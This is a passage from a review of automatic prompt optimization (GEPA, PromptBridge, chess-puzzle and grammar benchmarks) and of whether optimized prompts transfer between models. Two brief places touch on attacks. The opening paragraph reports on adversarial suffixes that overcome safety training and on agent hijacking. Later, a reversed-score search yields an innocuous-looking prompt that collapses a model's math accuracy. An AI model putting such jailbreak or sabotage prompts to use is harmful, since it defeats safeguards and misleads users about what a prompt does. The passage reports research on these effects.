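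*SALSA* (2026) reports the opposite for open models. Its suffixes, based on several smaller models, succeeded on 100% of tests on Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, which belong to other families. The two results are compatible because Hofer and colleagues needed an agent to carry out a specific action, while *SALSA* tested whether suffixes can overcome a model's safety training. All the recipients outside the Qwen family in the agent study were also closed services, which may filter their inputs in ways outsiders can't see. Meade and colleagues gave this as a reason to draw few conclusions from closed models. The newest recipients in either comparison date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

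## Prompts evolved by a language model for chess puzzles

When a language model writes the candidate prompts, the winner is usually readable, unlike the nonsense that usually results from swapping single tokens, but it can still be very odd. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, had three open models optimize their own prompts for grade-school math problems. For Llama2-70B, a search on 50 problems chose an instruction that tells a commander to plot a course through turbulence, followed by answers that begin "Captain's Log". With 100 problems, the search chose a story in which the life of a president's adviser depends on the solution. For Llama2-13B, it chose an instruction to solve 2x + 3 = 7, which was not one of the problems.

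There is better evidence that these prompts are odd than that they help. With the starship prompt, Llama2-70B scored 66% on the problems used in the search and 52% on 50 others. It scored 60% on those 50 with no system message. In the searches with 100 problems, only the smallest model, Mistral-7B, scored higher on unseen problems with the prompt found for it than with no system message (39% against 35%).

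The prompts differed from model to model, but Battle and Gollapudi did not test any model's prompt on another model. Since each model wrote its own prompts, the differences may reflect how each model tends to write rather than what it responds to. Later work uses better search methods and tests the resulting prompts on other models.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, the optimizer that revises prompts using written feedback, repeats a short cycle. Agrawal and colleagues describe it for systems that use several prompts, but the steps are easier to follow with one:

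1. Set some examples aside for validation. Start a pool that contains only the original prompt, and score that prompt on each validation example.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the frozen model with it on a small batch of other examples. Agrawal and colleagues used three at a time.
3. Record what the model wrote, its score on each example and a written comment. If the task is to write a program, the comment might be the compiler's error message.
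4. Show the prompt and these records to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score has not improved, discard the prompt. If it has, add the prompt to the pool and score it on every validation example.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

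In step 4, the writer is asked to include any strategy that would work on other examples, along with specialized facts about the task, because the model may not have those facts later. Both could help other models too. But the writer sees only the source model's mistakes, so much of the prompt may address problems that other models don't have.

In step 2, GEPA selects a prompt based on scores on individual validation examples rather than the best average. It keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one example, then drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. GEPA then picks at random from the remaining prompts, which form the Pareto frontier, favoring those that are best on more examples.

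Suppose prompt A solves validation puzzles 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. A dominates B, so GEPA drops B. A is among the best on three puzzles and C on one, so GEPA picks A three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter. A search that always picked the prompt with the best average score would never build on C, even though only C solves puzzle 4.

Agrawal and colleagues compared these rules on four tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B. Picking from the Pareto frontier raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping a pool of the top four.

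*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the full history of one prompt search on competition math problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The one-line starting prompt scored 0.859 on a validation measure combining correctness, format and completed calls. The first revision told the model to output only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals, and scored 0.868. A revision of that prompt added the expected format for multiple-choice answers and reminders for particular areas of math, and scored 0.919. Two more proposals failed on their small batches. A final one scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it did better on some problems.

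On 250 unseen problems, the winning prompt raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. Some of that gain came from answers that had been nearly right and now matched the answer key's format. This helps anyone who needs that format, but the model didn't necessarily solve that many more problems.

The same procedure can search for harmful prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and required that the prompt still describe the task correctly. The search produced an ordinary instruction with added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. This prompt lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, from 76% to 10%. In most responses the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in, which a person reading the prompt would have little reason to expect.

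### GEPA's prompts on a second model

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA entirely with Qwen3-8B, then used the finished prompts on the commercial model GPT-4.1 Mini. The table compares these prompts with the originals and with those GEPA found on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

| Task | Original prompt | From Qwen3-8B | From GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
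| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| AIME-2025 (contest math) | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The transferred prompts improved GPT-4.1 Mini's score by an average of 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points it gained from prompts optimized on it directly. Three rival optimizers run directly on GPT-4.1 Mini produced gains of 3.3 to 6.1 points. Here, using a better optimizer mattered more than running the search on the model that would use the prompts.

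The transferred gain varies widely between tasks, and HotpotQA alone accounts for half of it. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to write search queries, Qwen's prompts raised scores by an average of 18.0 points and GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts by 18.2. On the two math tasks, the average gains were 2.2 and 8.0 points, respectively.

One likely reason is that the prompts for document search describe the system around the model. For example, GEPA's advice on finding what the first search missed applies to any model in the same system. The math prompts have no such system to describe. They also raised the score of Qwen3-8B itself by only about 4 points, so there was less improvement to transfer.

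Giummarra and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their version of HotpotQA, the model received ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed. GEPA did not improve either of the two models they tested, and for one of them it returned the original prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, in one direction. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, tried more recipient models and concluded that optimized prompts are highly specific to one model. They ran a simplified GEPA on DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested the resulting prompts on GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were writing algebra proofs that a computer can check and answering difficult science questions from GPQA.

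The paper's conclusion depends on the baseline. Compared with the prompts that the search started from, the final prompts raised four of the recipient models' six scores by 2.8 to 11.1 points and left Claude's two scores unchanged. Compared with a detailed hand-written prompt, they raised two scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. All the percentages are consistent with a 36-question test, in which one question is worth 2.8 points. Each of the three losses was 2.8 points, so these results can't show that the prompts fit only DeepSeek.

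### The chess benchmark

Lesort and colleagues tested more models and more optimizers, using 559 puzzles for training and 559 for testing, all from the chess website Lichess. The puzzles take one to five moves to solve and have difficulty ratings from 400 to 2,800. For each position, the model receives the board in a standard text notation, the side to move and a list of legal moves, and must return one move. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches the reference solution.

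This scorer takes little compute and is hard to exploit. It checks only the move, so a confident tone or a longer answer doesn't raise the score. It can be too strict, because a good move that differs from the reference gets no credit.

All eight frozen models started from the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers on them, usually three times each:

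- **GEPA** works as described above. Its comments say, for example, that a move was legal but missed the tactic.
- **COPRO** rewrites the instruction repeatedly and sees only the scores.
- **BootstrapFewShot** leaves the instruction alone and adds solved puzzles as examples.
- **BootstrapRandomSearch** tries many sets of solved puzzles and keeps the best.
- **MIPROv2** searches over combinations of instructions and examples.
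- **SIMBA** compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a written rule or a solved example.

Optimizers that needed a language model to write instructions all used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The writer was therefore the same for every source model, which removes an ambiguity in Battle and Gollapudi's experiment. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved with the starting prompt and with each model's best optimizer.

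| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimizer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | +0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | +2.0, significant |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | +2.0, significant |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | +1.8, significant |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | +7.6, significant |
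| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 (prompt unchanged) | 0.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | +0.8 |

Four models improved significantly. Flash Lite improved the most, solving about 42 more of the 559 puzzles, which moved it ahead of Luna and Muse Spark. Those two may have had less to gain from advice on how to look for a move because they write long reasoning before they answer, while Flash Lite replies almost immediately. But GPT-4o Mini also replies immediately, and it barely improved.

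Lesort and colleagues made 43 comparisons between an optimizer and the starting prompt, but didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. At the 5% level they used, about two would be significant by chance if no optimizer had any effect. Fourteen were significant, so chance can't explain most of them.

A bigger limitation is that each test compares repeated runs on the same 559 puzzles. The tests show that a gain is stable on those puzzles, but they don't account for chance in which puzzles were included. This matters most for small gains, such as DeepSeek's 1.8 points, which amount to about ten puzzles.

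For the three strongest models with significant gains, the improvement came mostly from puzzles rated below 2,200, especially short ones and those that end in checkmate within two moves. Qwen lost 0.8 points on puzzles rated between 1,400 and 1,600, even though its overall score rose. On longer puzzles, the models usually found more of the individual moves but rarely found the whole sequence.

Lesort and colleagues also graded the moves in the longer puzzles with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. They measured regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the model's move than its own best move, in hundredths of a pawn. With the optimized prompts, median regret fell from 1,059 to 568 for Flash Lite and from 5,723 to 1,935 for DeepSeek. Qwen's median did not change, and its mean fell slightly. The optimizers never used this measure, so these results are good evidence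 that at least Flash Lite and DeepSeek chose better moves and didn't only match the reference solutions more often.

### What the winning prompts contained

Nothing in the published chess prompts resembles the starship story. Lesort and colleagues had a language model sort the text of the best prompts into chess advice, formatting instructions, examples and descriptions of a role for the model to play. GEPA's prompts consisted mostly of long passages of chess advice, plus formatting instructions and a role. The winning prompts averaged between 2,100 and 3,600 characters.

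SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite, which brought the largest gain, averaged only 930 characters. About 78% of that was examples and the rest was chess guidance. In one of the three runs, SIMBA left the starting instruction unchanged and added three solved positions.

The examples may help Flash Lite choose moves, or they may just show it how to format an answer. With the starting prompt, 4.9% of its answers were illegal moves, even though the prompt listed all the legal ones. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting can cause such errors. They don't report how many illegal answers remained on the puzzles after optimization, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from fixing them.

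Flash Lite's response to examples was unusual. The four optimizers that select solved puzzles raised its score by 6.1 to 7.6 points, while COPRO and GEPA raised it by 2.8 and 0.7. BootstrapFewShot, which adds only examples, lowered the average scores of four of the seven other models. Luna's fell by 8.5 points, from 31.7% to 23.2%. Each model's examples came from a search on that same model, so a mismatch between the model they were chosen for and the model that received them can't explain the drops.

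### The transfer matrix

To test transfer, Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven source models and ran it unchanged on all eight models. Luna was only a recipient, because its best prompt was the starting one. Excluding the cases where a model ran its own prompt, there were 49 source-recipient pairs. The recipient's average score rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

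The 31 rises against 16 falls suggest some real transfer, because rises and falls should be about equally common if the prompts had no effect on other models. But the 49 pairs involve only seven prompts, and the prompt from Jev 1.13 produced a rise in all seven of its pairs. Without that prompt, the count is 24 rises, 16 falls and two unchanged, which is closer to even.

Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. The smallest gain is one puzzle out of 559, so it means very little. The largest gain took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, although Jev itself solves fewer than one puzzle in ten.

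DeepSeek's best optimizer averaged only 16.3% over three prompts, whereas Jev's prompt was the best of many, so the comparison slightly favors Jev. Even so, the published spread between runs implies that none of the prompts from DeepSeek's own searches scored above about 16.6%. Those searches therefore missed at least one better prompt for DeepSeek.

This may be because Jev, unlike the other models, picks from the list of legal moves instead of generating text. It can't make an illegal move or format an answer badly, so a search on Jev can raise the score only by finding prompts that lead to better choices among legal moves. Advice of that kind is more likely to help other models. This explanation is a guess, since the benchmark includes only one such model.

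The prompt from Flash Lite had the largest native gain but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. This fits the earlier results, where examples helped Flash Lite far more than any other model. The prompt is clearly fitted to its target model, while Jev's is the best candidate for a general improvement at chess puzzles.

Lesort and colleagues report significant gains from other models' prompts for Qwen, Jev, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek. They don't report one for Flash Lite, although it gained the most from its own prompts. A model that gains a lot from its own optimized prompts therefore doesn't necessarily gain from another model's.

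### How the source prompts were chosen

Lesort and colleagues chose each source prompt by its score on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. For most models they chose from 15 or more runs, so the best prompt's score is probably partly due to luck. This selection bias inflates the native gains most, but it can also inflate the transferred gains if a prompt happens to suit these puzzles for several models. They could have avoided the problem by choosing prompts by their training scores or by testing the chosen prompts on new puzzles, which the benchmark's scripts can easily generate.

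Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers every time it ran with the same prompt, which left no variation for the matrix's significance tests. Lesort and colleagues therefore marked every nonzero difference for Haiku as significant, so even one extra solved puzzle would count. This makes the matrix weak evidence that Haiku benefited from other models' prompts.

The starting prompt is also easy to improve on. Lesort and colleagues kept it minimal to see what each optimizer could discover from the same starting point, so the gains don't show that optimization beats a person who writes a careful prompt. If an optimized prompt tells the model to look at checks and captures first, and this helps several models, it counts as transfer in the matrix, although many chess players would have written the same advice.

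A careful hand-written prompt might not have been a harder baseline to beat. In Giummarra and colleagues' study, such a prompt raised math accuracy by 2 and 4 points on the two models, less than GEPA did, and lowered HotpotQA scores by more than 2 points on both. Including one would still be useful, because in the study by Pandey and colleagues the same prompts looked portable or model-specific depending on the baseline.

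### Transfer within a model family

The chess matrix provides almost no evidence on whether prompts transfer better between related models, because only one of its 49 pairs, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.6 Luna, involves two models from the same company.

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, looked at whether prompts optimized to help one model predict future events also help other models. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked well on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. Wilson calls the pattern tentative. DeepSeek-R1 also hadn't improved when prompts were optimized for it directly, so its poor result may be due to the model rather than the prompts.

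*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. It evolves sets of ten system prompts, standing instructions placed before the user's request, to make a model's creative answers more varied. Prompts evolved on Qwen3-1.7B improved all six measures of diversity and novelty on two Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters. Prompts evolved on models from other families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave Qwen3-1.7B 64–67% of the diversity gain and 79–83% of the novelty gain that it got from prompts evolved on Qwen3-1.7B itself.

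The two most novel prompts, however, had average quality ratings of 3.21 and 3.36, compared with 4.16 for the other eight. A transfer test that measured only novelty would have ranked those two highest.

### From puzzles to play

So far, transfer has meant keeping the task and changing the model. One can also keep the model and change the task. If S′ is the score on a new task, the transferred gain of a prompt pᴬ across tasks is

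S′(A, pᴬ) − S′(A, p₀)

where A is the source model in both terms and p₀ is the starting prompt. The two kinds of transfer are independent. In the earlier example of the railway company, the line about the holiday timetable helps almost any model answer travellers' questions, but it is useless for converting recipes.

Lesort and colleagues tested whether better puzzle solving leads to better play against Stockfish. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played from ten starting positions, three times with the starting prompt and three times with their best puzzle prompt. Play stopped after the model had made ten moves, or earlier if it made an illegal move or the game ended. The table gives the regret per move, again in hundredths of a pawn, and the number of games in which the model was checkmated.

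| Model | Mean regret | Median regret | Checkmated, out of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56.0 → 52.7 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

Mean regret fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Flash Lite, which had improved a lot on puzzles, played about as well as before. Its illegal moves rose from 5 in 278 attempts to 10 in 267.

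Puzzle prompts may be less useful in a game. A puzzle has a specific solution, often a forced sequence of checks and captures, and a prompt can tell the model to look for it. Most opening positions have no such sequence, and the best move may be to develop a piece. Advice to look for forcing moves first could even distract a model in those positions.

However, the experiment is too small to show that the prompts don't help. A few disastrous moves dominate the mean regret. With the optimized prompt, DeepSeek's mean fell from 3,384 to 73 in one opening and rose from 3,670 to 11,537 in another. Because the results vary this much, only a very large improvement would be statistically significant. Median regret, which is less sensitive to disastrous moves, fell for both DeepSeek and Qwen. The two models together were checkmated in 15 of 60 games, compared with 23 before, but this difference could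 be due to chance.

The two sets of moves also come from different positions, because a different move early on leads to a different game. A more precise test would use both prompts on the same ordinary positions and compare the regret on each position. Stockfish could grade the moves from thousands of positions with little compute, which would show whether the prompts improve a model's chess in general or only its ability to find a tactic when there is one.

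## Moving an optimized prompt to another production model

Companies that build products on a language model eventually have to replace it. The supplier may retire the model, a competitor may offer a cheaper or stronger one, or privacy rules may require a model the company can run on its own computers. By then the company has usually put a lot of work into tuning its prompts on the old model. In the chess transfer matrix, the prompt that most improved the model it was optimized on lowered the scores of most other models, and tuned prompts in production can fail in the same way.

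### Model drifting

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this problem model drifting. They measure it by running two prompts on the new model: the best prompt found on the old model and the best one found on the new model itself. With A as the old model and B as the new one,

drift from A to B = S(B, pᴬ) − S(B, pᴮ)

Drift equals the transferred gain from A to B minus B's native gain, because the baseline score cancels out. It can be negative even when the old prompt improves B's score over the baseline. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 9.0 points from the prompts that GEPA found on Qwen3-8B and 12.2 points from those it found on GPT-4.1 Mini, a drift of −3.2 points.

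Wang and colleagues measured drift on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded by running the code. With the prompt optimized for GPT-5, GPT-5 solved 99.4% of the problems and Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.7%. Llama solved 79.5% with its own optimized prompt, so the drift was −10.8 points. When GPT-5 used the prompt optimized for Llama, the drift was only −2.4 points, or four problems.

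Llama also scored 68.7% with the default prompt, so GPT-5's prompt neither hurt nor helped it. Searching for a prompt on Llama itself did raise its score, though the gain may be somewhat inflated because the search used 50 calibration questions that apparently came from HumanEval.

### How PromptBridge translates a prompt

A company with hundreds of prompts may not want to run a new search for each one. PromptBridge tries to learn the differences between two models once and apply them to every prompt. It trains no weights, unlike the rewriters trained by reinforcement learning. The steps are:

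1. Collect some practice tasks. Wang and colleagues used 54 programming tasks.
2. For each task, search for a good prompt on the old model and another on the new model. As in GEPA, a language model (here GPT-5) proposes the revisions.
3. Show GPT-5 the pairs of prompts and have it describe how the new model's prompts differ from the old model's.
4. For a new task, give GPT-5 the old prompt and this description, and have it write a version for the new model.

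The last step needs no graded examples from the new task, but it works only if the differences between the old and new prompts are similar from task to task. To check this, Wang and colleagues turned prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and subtracted the old prompt's vector from the new one's. The differences pointed in broadly similar directions across five programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similar vectors don't guarantee similar results.

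The score used in step 2 limits what can be learned from the description. On the practice tasks, 80% of the score measures how closely the model's answer resembles a reference text, and 20% measures the form of the code, mostly whether it parses and defines the required function. A search with this score will favor prompts that get answers into the expected form, whether or not they improve the model's programming.

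### What PromptBridge recovered

The main test moved prompts from GPT-4o to three other models. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on five programming benchmarks. For the simple rewrite, GPT-5 received the new model's name but no description of how prompts for that model should differ.

| New model | GPT-4o's prompt | Simple rewrite by GPT-5 | PromptBridge | Search on the new model |
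|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | not given |

PromptBridge added about 5.5 points on each model, which is nearly as much as a direct search added on o3 and more than it added on o4-mini. The "best" prompt in the definition of drift is therefore only the best one that a particular search found.

The description of the differences evidently helped, since PromptBridge beat the simple rewrite on average for all three models. But on HumanEval with Llama, most of the improvement required no knowledge of how Llama's prompts differ from GPT-4o's. The simple rewrite raised the score from 68.7% to 78.7%, and PromptBridge raised it to 79.9%.

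It is also doubtful how much of the 5.5 points was lost in the first place, because Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's prompt in these tests can also be viewed as a default prompt. On that view, the table mainly shows that PromptBridge can improve an ordinary prompt for a new model, which is useful but different from restoring the performance of a tuned prompt.

PromptBridge's tests with software agents did start from tuned prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in real code repositories, a prompt search raised o4-mini's success rate from 38.6% to 42.2%. With PromptBridge's version of that prompt, o3 solved 27% more tasks than with the unchanged prompt, Llama solved 16% more and GPT-4o solved 2.5% more. These are relative increases, so they look larger than differences in percentage points.

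On Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks, the search raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%, a gain of only three tasks. This gain did not transfer to o3, where the tuned prompt did no better than the default.

### Task rules and output format

If only some parts of a prompt depend on the model, a company could keep the rest when it switches models. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Amazon in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*. Their models read product listings and fill in attributes such as a laptop's screen size or a shirt's color. The dataset contains 128,000 labelled instances, and people checked about half of them.

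Each prompt is divided into three parts. The semantic part defines the attributes and the rules for labelling them. The structural part specifies the output, including its JSON format (a standard layout that programs can read) and what to write when a value is missing. The interface part covers the conventions of a particular model or supplier, such as how to mark the system message.

The method keeps the semantic part unchanged and searches for better versions of the other two. It rejects any prompt whose output breaks the required format or a policy. Among the remaining prompts, it looks for the highest value of

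J − λ · Risk

where J is the score for correct attributes, Risk penalizes violations and answers that change from run to run, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Most searches settled after 8 to 13 trials.

The method raised Nova Lite's score from 75.1 with a standard prompt to 76.5, close to the 76.6 that experts achieved by adapting the prompt by hand. Nova Pro's score rose from 74.8 to 76.3 and Nova Premier's from 77.5 to 77.9. All these figures are for text-only input. The scores rose because the models found more of the attributes, though precision fell by up to one point on the two smaller models.

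Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that task directives transfer reliably, whereas output schemas and supplier-specific formatting need adjustment. The results are consistent with this, because models did well even when the semantic part of the prompt hadn't been rewritten for them. But the search never varied that part, so the experiment didn't test whether model-specific rules would have worked better.

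### Instructions and layout

*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) did optimize the two kinds of content separately. In its task, a model reads a group chat in which several conversations overlap and decides which conversation each message belongs to. One part of the prompt explains the task, and the other lays out the chat messages as text. The researchers used GEPA to optimize each part separately for Qwen3.5-9B, then tested the resulting prompts on Gemma-4-12B.

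They repeated this with four ways of asking the question. The model matches the new message either to an earlier message it replies to or to a whole conversation it continues, with or without seeing later messages. The table gives the average of seven measures of how well the model's groups match people's.

| The model picks | Qwen, new instructions | Qwen, new layout | Gemma, new instructions | Gemma, new layout |
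|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message | 57.7 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 48.9 |
| A message, seeing later ones | 57.4 | 55.1 | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| A conversation | 56.5 | 65.2 | 69.7 | 49.1 |
| A conversation, seeing later messages | 54.9 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 72.5 |

The optimized layouts improved Qwen's score over the starting prompt in all four cases but lowered Gemma's in three. In the first row, the search found no better instructions, so 57.7 and 65.3 are also the starting prompt's scores. The optimized layout in that row raised Qwen's score by 3.6 points and cut Gemma's by 16.4. In the other three rows, the new instructions beat the starting prompt on Gemma, even though they didn't consistently help Qwen.

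Takada and colleagues also tested the prompts in the third row on two other collections of chats. With the new layout, Qwen scored between 62.9 and 65.3 on all three collections, while Gemma scored between 46.9 and 49.1. The layout worked about equally well for Qwen on each collection, so it wasn't merely fitted to the chats used in the search, but it didn't suit Gemma.

But layouts can transfer. The layout in the last row was the best for Qwen, and on Gemma it beat both the starting prompt and the new instructions. It listed the participants in each conversation and marked the later messages as ones the model could not choose. It also contained brief advice to consider meaning and not just who was speaking, although the optimizer was supposed to leave instructions out of the layout. That advice may partly explain why the layout transferred.

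Takada and colleagues ran only one search for each setting, so another search might have found layouts that suit both models. The drop on Gemma may also be due to formatting errors. If the model's answer isn't a valid message or conversation number after three attempts, the program starts a new conversation. A layout that makes Gemma give the number in the wrong form would lower its score even if it had identified the right message or conversation, and the published measures don't separate such cases from wrong answers.

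### A prompt that corrects one model's habit

In Karpo and Chernodub's grammar study, it is easier to see why a prompt suits one model and not another. Their measure combines precision P, the share of a model's changes that match those of human correctors, with recall R, the share of the human corrections that the model makes:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight because a program that rewrites correct sentences serves learners poorly. Gemini 3 Flash often did this with the unoptimized prompt. The prompt tuned on Gemini tells the model to leave anything doubtful alone and adds that "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake." The table shows how each model's results changed when this prompt replaced the unoptimized one.

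| Model | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8 → 65.5 | 53.1 → 42.4 | 55.2 → 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 39.5 → 36.6 | 57.6 → 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.0 → 65.7 | 41.6 → 31.7 | 55.8 → 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 61.5 | 24.8 → 6.8 | 48.5 → 23.6 |

With the new prompt, all four models found fewer of the errors. For Gemini and Claude, the higher precision more than made up for this. Qwen, already the most cautious of the four, corrected almost nothing.

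Every model in the table received fifteen sentences at a time, while Qwen's baseline of 50.7 came from batches of five. The larger batch accounts for only about 2 of the 27 points between 50.7 and 23.6, and the prompt accounts for the rest.

The Gemini prompt also helped a larger model from the same family, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 72.9 to 78.3 on a test set that was not used in the tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to make many changes, so the same warning was useful.

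The prompt tuned on Qwen, by contrast, transferred well. Compared with the unoptimized prompt in batches of five, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 54.3 to 54.9, Claude from 57.1 to 58.5 and Gemini from 55.0 to 56.7. One of its few new rules is to add a missing comma after an introductory word such as "However". The prompts tuned on Claude and Gemini contain a similar rule. This rule describes what the human correctors count as an error, so any model can use it.

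Other changes to Qwen's prompt concerned formatting. One rule forbade bold and italic markup in the output. The largest gain came from presenting the worked examples as an earlier exchange between a user and the model. This format may suit how Qwen was trained without explaining grammar any better.

### The effect of single edits

Knowing which edits work in general would help before moving a prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) sorts the edits that optimizers make by labels from a language model, by surface features of the text and by recurring patterns. Under all three methods, some kinds of edit were associated with larger gains on one type of task and smaller gains on another. On math-type benchmarks, for example, adding meta-instructions (advice on how to go about the work) was associated with smaller gains.

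This is an observational study, so the edits may not have caused the differences. For example, an optimizer might add more advice when a task is going badly. The study also compares types of task rather than models. Still, if the value of an edit depends this much on the task, there is little reason to expect it to be the same for every model.

### Why much of the lost gain looks like target-specific fit

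In these studies, the optimized prompts often improved the source model's work, at least by standards that are hard to cheat. HumanEval runs the code, and the dialogue and grammar studies compare answers with human judgments, so it's unlikely that most of the gains were exploits. They also weren't general improvements, because the same layout or warning made another model worse. Target-specific fit explains both facts, because the prompt corrected a habit or supplied a format that mattered for only one of the models.

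The grammar prompt is the clearest case, though whether it improved the work depends partly on what the user wants. With the optimized prompt, Gemini made fewer needless changes but missed more errors, so someone who needs every mistake found would prefer the old prompt.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much format alone might matter. They ran MIPROv2, one of the optimizers from the chess study, on o4-mini with 50 questions from each benchmark. With the resulting prompts, o4-mini solved 98.8% of HumanEval but only 16.0% of MBPP, another set of fairly simple programming problems, where the default prompt had scored 79.1%. The model could obviously still program, so its answers probably no longer had the form that the grading program expected.

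PromptBridge also tested a system in which one agent writes code and another debugs it using sample inputs and outputs. With Llama replacing all the models in the system, it solved 87.6% of HumanEval with the existing prompts and 87.8% with PromptBridge's versions. A system that can repair faulty answers may depend less on a prompt that prevents them. However, the existing prompts were general-purpose, so there was no gain from tuning to lose.

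One reason to doubt this explanation is that the tuned prompt may never have improved the old model's accuracy on new examples. In an exploratory test in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's accuracy on unseen legal questions fell by more than 5 points as an optimizer kept revising the prompt, even though the model stayed the same. Karpo and Chernodub's prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also slightly lowered those models' scores on a second test set. A company should therefore test a tuned prompt on new examples with the old model before concluding that the new model caused the problem.

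The loss might also come from chance in the search. If prompts from repeated searches on one model varied in quality as much as prompts from different models, the loss would have little to do with fit to a particular model. Takada and colleagues ran each search only once, so they can't rule this out.

Researchers could test the role of format by grading answers only on their content. If the new model still did badly, format would not be the problem. They could also combine the old model's task rules with the new model's own format and examples. If that did not restore the gain, the task rules would be the part that does not transfer. None of these studies isolates the effect of answer length, so its contribution remains a guess.

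People could compare the old model's answers with and without the tuned prompt, without knowing which were which. If they found no improvement, the higher score would look more like an exploit, and there would be little reason to move the prompt.

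## Trained models that rewrite prompts or give advice

Unlike PromptBridge, some methods train a second model to write the frozen model's input. The results of the search are then stored in the second model's weights rather than in one finished prompt. An engineer can transfer them to another model by copying a prompt, as in the chess study, or by having the second model write new text for that model.

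### The training loop

PRewrite, the rewriter that Kong and colleagues built, starts from a rough instruction such as "Answer the question" and improves it by trial and error:

1. The rewriter writes a new instruction, with some randomness so that its attempts differ.
2. The frozen model answers practice questions with that instruction.
3. The scorer grades the answers, and the grade becomes the reward.
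4. The training algorithm changes only the rewriter's weights, so that instructions with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

The training loop needs only answers from the frozen model, so it also works with closed models. The researchers compute gradients through the rewriter, which they control.

A reward of 0.6 doesn't by itself show whether an instruction is good, because the practice questions may be easy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, therefore samples several instructions from the same starting point and compares each reward with the group's average. If four instructions score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the average is 0.5. The third instruction becomes more likely, the first and fourth become less likely, and the second stays about the same. Singhal and colleagues sampled 12,800 prompts in groups of eight and graded each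 prompt on the ten questions that the writer had seen.

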